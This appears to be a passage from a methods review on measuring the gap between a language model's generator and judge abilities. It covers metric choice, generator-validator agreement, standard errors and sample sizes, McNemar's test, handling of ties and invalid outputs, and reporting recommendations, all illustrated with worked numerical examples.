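### Choosing a metric for a purpose

**Selecting answers.** If a system will generate several answers and show the user one, best-of-n measures the benefit directly. The experimenter should use the same n as the system, because the ranking of judges can change with n. They should compare the result with G, with a majority vote where one is possible, and with the judge's own answers if the judge is a different model. The last two may take less compute than selection.

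*Selecting or Solving?* recommends skipping the judge where the vote is close to its ceiling, and otherwise using a clearly stronger judge from another model family. If that judge still doesn't beat the vote, the paper recommends using the vote or the judge's own answers, whichever is more accurate. The limit of about 87% is based on only two sets of candidates, so it may not hold elsewhere.

**Training on accepted answers.** Filtering measures how much more accurate the training data become, but the trained model's performance doesn't depend on accuracy alone. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions to mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem. Keeping every accepted solution gave more training data than keeping only the first for each problem, but the resulting model did worse. One possible reason is that problems with many accepted solutions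 got too much weight.

Suppose the generator solves half the questions 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. With the judge from the running example, 57% of the accepted answers then come from the easier half. An experimenter should therefore weight the questions as they are weighted in the training data when computing the filtering gain, and should still check the trained model.

If people will ask a model whether a claim is true, the accuracy of its verdicts is the right starting point, corrected for guessing as Davidson and colleagues do. The test claims should be as plausible as the ones users will bring, and a similar share should be false.

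Balanced accuracy doesn't reflect how poorly the judge in the running example performs when one claim in ten is false. The judge is then right less often than a user who believes every claim, and only 27% of the claims it calls false are actually false.

**Helping people supervise models.** Here a person will read the critiques, so a person should rate them in the test. The critique score C with a human check is suitable if the person's task is to choose between answers. If the task is to find flaws, counting the flaws people find with and without the model's critiques is better. Saunders and colleagues did this and found that labellers reported about 50% more flaws with the critiques. The raters in the test should have the same expertise and time as the people who will do the work.

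To learn instead whether a model detects flaws it doesn't state, the experimenter needs a version of C in which the model assesses its own critiques.

### Agreement between answers and verdicts

Some researchers use "generator-validator gap" to mean a lack of agreement between a model's answers and its verdicts. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025) measure agreement by converting two probabilities to log-odds and correlating them across many questions and answers. One is the probability that the model produces a given answer, judged by the answer's first word or word fragment. The other is the probability that it says "yes" when asked whether that answer is correct.

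The measure can reveal contradictions. Gemma-2-2B's most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of" was "fruit", but it output "no" when asked whether olives are fruit.

But a correlation doesn't show which skill is better, or whether either is good. Suppose a question has one correct and one wrong answer, and the judge always prefers the one the generator is more likely to give, so judge and generator agree perfectly. If the generator gives the correct answer 60% of the time, letting the judge choose between two samples raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.84, a GD gap of +0.24. If the generator gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, the same judge lowers accuracy from 0.40 to 0.16, a gap of −0.24.

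Training can even improve agreement while making both skills worse. Rodriguez and colleagues trained models to rank answers in the same order as judges and as generators. These are the results for Gemma-2-2B on correct answers to TriviaQA questions, as percentages:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two kinds of confidence | 19.4 | 56.8 |
| Correct answers accepted by the judge | 63.7 | 39.8 |
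| Generator's score for ranking the correct answer highly | 52.8 | 9.6 |

By this definition the gap became much smaller, but the model accepted fewer correct answers and was far less likely to produce them. On a test of word categories, however, the same method raised the correlation from 76.4 to 94.2 with little loss of accuracy. Agreement is a reasonable goal for anyone who wants a consistent model, but researchers should report it separately from G and D.

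### Using the same candidates for both scores

A measured gap also needs an error bar, whose size depends heavily on whether the experimenter scores G on the same answers that the judge chooses from.

Suppose G is the average grade of the judge's two candidates. If both are right or both are wrong, the judge's pick has the same grade as the average, so the question contributes nothing to the gap. In a mixed pair, with one right and one wrong answer, the average is ½, so the difference is +½ if the judge picks the right answer and −½ if it picks the wrong one.

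In the running example, 32% of pairs are mixed. The variance of the difference for one question is

0.32 × ¼ − 0.056² = 0.077

With N questions, the standard error of the gap is √(0.077 / N), so the gap of 0.056 is two standard errors from zero when N is about 98.

If the experimenter measures G on a separate sample, the variances of the two scores add up instead:

0.856 × 0.144 + 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.283

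The same precision now takes about 361 questions. Two designs fall in between:

| How the experimenter scores G | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Average of the judge's two candidates | 98 |
| One of those candidates, drawn at random | 200 |
| Average of two new answers | 259 |
| One new answer | 361 |

Jiang and colleagues drew one of the judge's candidates at random. Averaging over all of them would have made their gap estimates more precise without more sampling.

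Ninety-eight questions are a minimum, because with that many, random variation would put the measured gap below two standard errors about half the time. An 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level requires about 190 questions.

The number of mixed pairs matters more than the number of questions. At p = 0.95, the same judge needs about 340 questions instead of 98, but the expected number of mixed pairs is about 32 in both cases. If no pairs are mixed, adding questions of the same kind doesn't help.

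Some researchers therefore score the judge only on questions with both correct and wrong samples, because every selection method gets the same score on the other questions. Singh and colleagues do this in one of their comparisons, and so does *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026). In the second study, a trained verifier reduced the error rate on an arithmetic puzzle to 3.1%, from 24.7% with a majority vote.

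Leaving out the other questions makes the gaps between judges look larger but doesn't weaken the comparison. In the running example, the gap is 0.175 on mixed pairs and 0.056 on all questions. To convert one figure into the other, a reader needs to know that 32% of the pairs were mixed.

### Other sources of error

Sampling more answers per question can also make the estimate of a gap more precise. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes between noise due to the choice of questions and noise in a model's answers to them. When two models answer the same questions, much of the question noise cancels out of the gap between their scores, because the same questions tend to be hard for both. The answer noise is then usually larger, and averaging over several answers per question reduces it.

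Wang's example is HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If two models score around 50%, the difference between them must be about 11 points to be significant when the analysis ignores that both attempted the same problems. A paired analysis lowers this to about 8 points, and averaging over many answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The earlier advice to add questions instead of samples applies to measuring G alone, where the difficulty of the questions does not cancel out.

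Eight answers to a question can supply four separate pairs for measuring the GD gap. In the running example, where all questions are alike, 25 questions with four pairs each would be about as informative as 98 questions with one pair each. On a real benchmark, however, the gap varies between questions, and extra answers to the same questions don't reduce the error from that variation.

Standard errors should allow for related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recalculated the standard error for DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made it three times as large. The same problem can arise in the 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, which has several summaries of each text. They resampled whole texts to calculate some of their error bars. Those bars show one standard error in each direction, so a reader has to double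 them to get roughly a 95% interval.

Published error bars may generally be too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%. A gap reported as two standard errors from zero would then be only 0.8 to 1.2 standard errors away.

Testing many models on many tasks also produces some significant results by chance. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such tests, corrected for this and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models on a public ranking were not significant.

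### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a common way to check whether two paired scores differ when every answer is either right or wrong. It uses only the questions that count as a success on one score and a failure on the other.

Let b be the number of questions where the judge's pick is right and the generator's answer is wrong, and c the number where it is the other way round. If selection makes no difference, each of these questions is equally likely to count towards b or c, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

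(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. When b + c is small, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.

Suppose the running example has 200 questions, and one candidate is drawn at random for each question as the generator's answer. About 64 pairs will be mixed. In half of them the random draw is the answer the judge picked, which leaves about 32 questions for the test. If b = 22 and c = 10, the statistic is 4.5, and the exact probability of a result at least this uneven is 0.05.

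An experimenter can use all 64 mixed pairs by counting how often the judge picked the correct answer. With 43 correct picks and 21 wrong ones, the same formula gives 7.6, and the exact probability is below 0.01. This analysis uses the same judge and answers as the first, but twice as many of the informative pairs.

### Non-significant results near the ceiling

When p is close to 1, few pairs are mixed, so the test may have too little data to detect even a useful judge. Suppose an experimenter tests the running judge on 100 questions at p = 0.95. Nine pairs are mixed, and the judge picks the correct answer in six of them. The exact p-value is 0.51.

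The measured gap is +0.015, with a 95% interval from about −0.014 to +0.044, and the measured headroom is 0.045. The data are therefore compatible with a judge that is harmful, useless or nearly perfect. The interval shows this range of possibilities, which reporting only "no significant gap" would hide.

A judge that mostly follows the majority vote causes a similar problem when the vote is the baseline. On TempCompass, Qwen3.5-27B agreed with the vote on 95.1% of questions when it judged its own answers. Its 0.9-point advantage over the vote had a p-value of 0.082, but fewer than 80 of about 1,570 questions could contribute to the test.

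GPT-4-turbo's small gain on GSM8K in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, from 93.6% to 94.3%, is another non-significant result near the ceiling, with a p-value of 0.39.

Some of the study's p-values also seem too high. GSM8K has 1,319 questions, and at these accuracies the two scores can differ on at most about 160 of them, so a one-sided McNemar's test would give a p-value of no more than about 0.27. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-2 13B gained 1.4 points over 17,944 questions. Its p-value should be below 0.04, but the published value is 0.07. The tests may have used fewer questions than the study lists, which could explain the high values. If so, some of the small positive gaps may be significant on the full sets.

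To argue that any gap is negligible, an experimenter should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and show that the whole confidence interval for the gap falls within that limit. Suppose the limit is two percentage points in either direction. With p = 0.80 and a judge that chooses at random, showing this takes about 800 questions, even if the measured gap is exactly zero.

### Ties and invalid outputs

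A judge that only accepts or rejects gives both answers the same verdict in many pairs. In the running example, this happens in half of the mixed pairs. The judge's pairwise accuracy is 0.675 if these ties count as half correct and 0.85 if they are left out. A reader who put 0.85 into the best-of-2 formula would conclude that the judge recovers 70% of the headroom instead of 35%.

Invalid outputs can change the sign of a gap. Suppose the running judge fails to make a valid choice on 10% of the questions, regardless of their difficulty. Four scoring rules give these results:

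| Rule for an invalid choice | D | GD gap |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as wrong | 0.770 | −0.030 |
| Use the worse candidate | 0.834 | +0.034 |
| Use a random candidate | 0.850 | +0.050 |
| Leave out the question | 0.856 | +0.056 |

If invalid outputs are more common on hard questions, leaving out the questions that produced them makes the remaining set easier than the full set. Lu and colleagues discard generator and judge outputs that lack a clearly marked answer, so their scores cover only the outputs that followed the format.

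On multiple-choice questions, a judge may also name an option that none of the candidates proposed. *Selecting or Solving?* compares three rules for scoring such choices. The first gives credit if the option is correct, the second gives no credit, and the third replaces the option with the nearest candidate. The first rule is the usual one, but it rewards the judge for solving the question. Such choices made up less than 1% of the total for some judges and about 13% for a weak one. The paper's strongest result on Video-Holmes was no longer significant under the second rule after correction for multiple tests.

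The order of the options can also matter. On EgoSchema, another set of video questions, Phi-3.5-Vision chose option A more often than it was correct, by 4 to 8 percentage points. Shuffling the options prevents this bias from systematically raising or lowering the score, but the judge will still make worse choices than it would without the bias.

### What to report

Another team can convert a published result to a different metric only if it knows how the experiment worked. The table lists the necessary details, with the running example filled in:

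| Detail | Running example | Why another team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on each question | 0.80 on all questions | To calculate the headroom |
| Share of correct and wrong answers accepted | t = 0.85, f = 0.50 | To convert between verdicts, selection and filtering |
| Number of candidates | 2 | To compare gaps and ceilings |
| Source of the candidates | Sampled from the generator | To judge how hard the wrong answers are to spot |
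| Baseline | Average of the same two answers | To interpret the sign |
| Ties and invalid outputs | Random choice; no invalid outputs | To recalculate pairwise accuracy and D |
| Critique rater | A reliable rater, or the model itself | To separate the critic's skill from the rater's |

Reporting only the average success rate is not enough, because when n = 2, an average of 0.80 is compatible with any headroom from 0 to 0.16. If a team can't publish results for each question, it can at least publish the share of mixed pairs, since half of that share is the headroom for two answers.

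The team should measure t and f on the generator's own answers, ideally with questions grouped by difficulty. If the judge gives graded scores, t and f depend on the acceptance threshold, so the team should also report pairwise accuracy between answers to the same question, and D for several values of n.

The report should give the model, prompt and sampling temperature used to generate the candidates. If people or another model wrote the wrong answers, the report should include examples. A team that uses pass@n or a majority vote as its baseline should also give the average score of a single sample, so that readers can calculate the GD gap.

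For critiques, the report should state whether a person, a program or a model rated them, how many critiques of each answer the rater saw, and how often the rater accepted valid critiques and invalid ones. Without those two acceptance rates, readers can't tell whether a low C is due to the critic or the rater.

Miller recommends publishing each difference with its standard error, its 95% interval and the correlation between the two scores. Readers need the correlation because they can't calculate the gap's standard error from the separate error bars for G and D alone. In the running example, which has 98 questions, the correlation is 0.64 and the gap's standard error is 0.028. Treating the scores as independent would give 0.046.

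Wang recommends releasing the result for every question, preferably with several answers to each. For a gap measurement, this means publishing each candidate's grade, the judge's score or verdict on that candidate, and each critique with its rating. Other researchers could then calculate the error bars and any of the measures in the first table.
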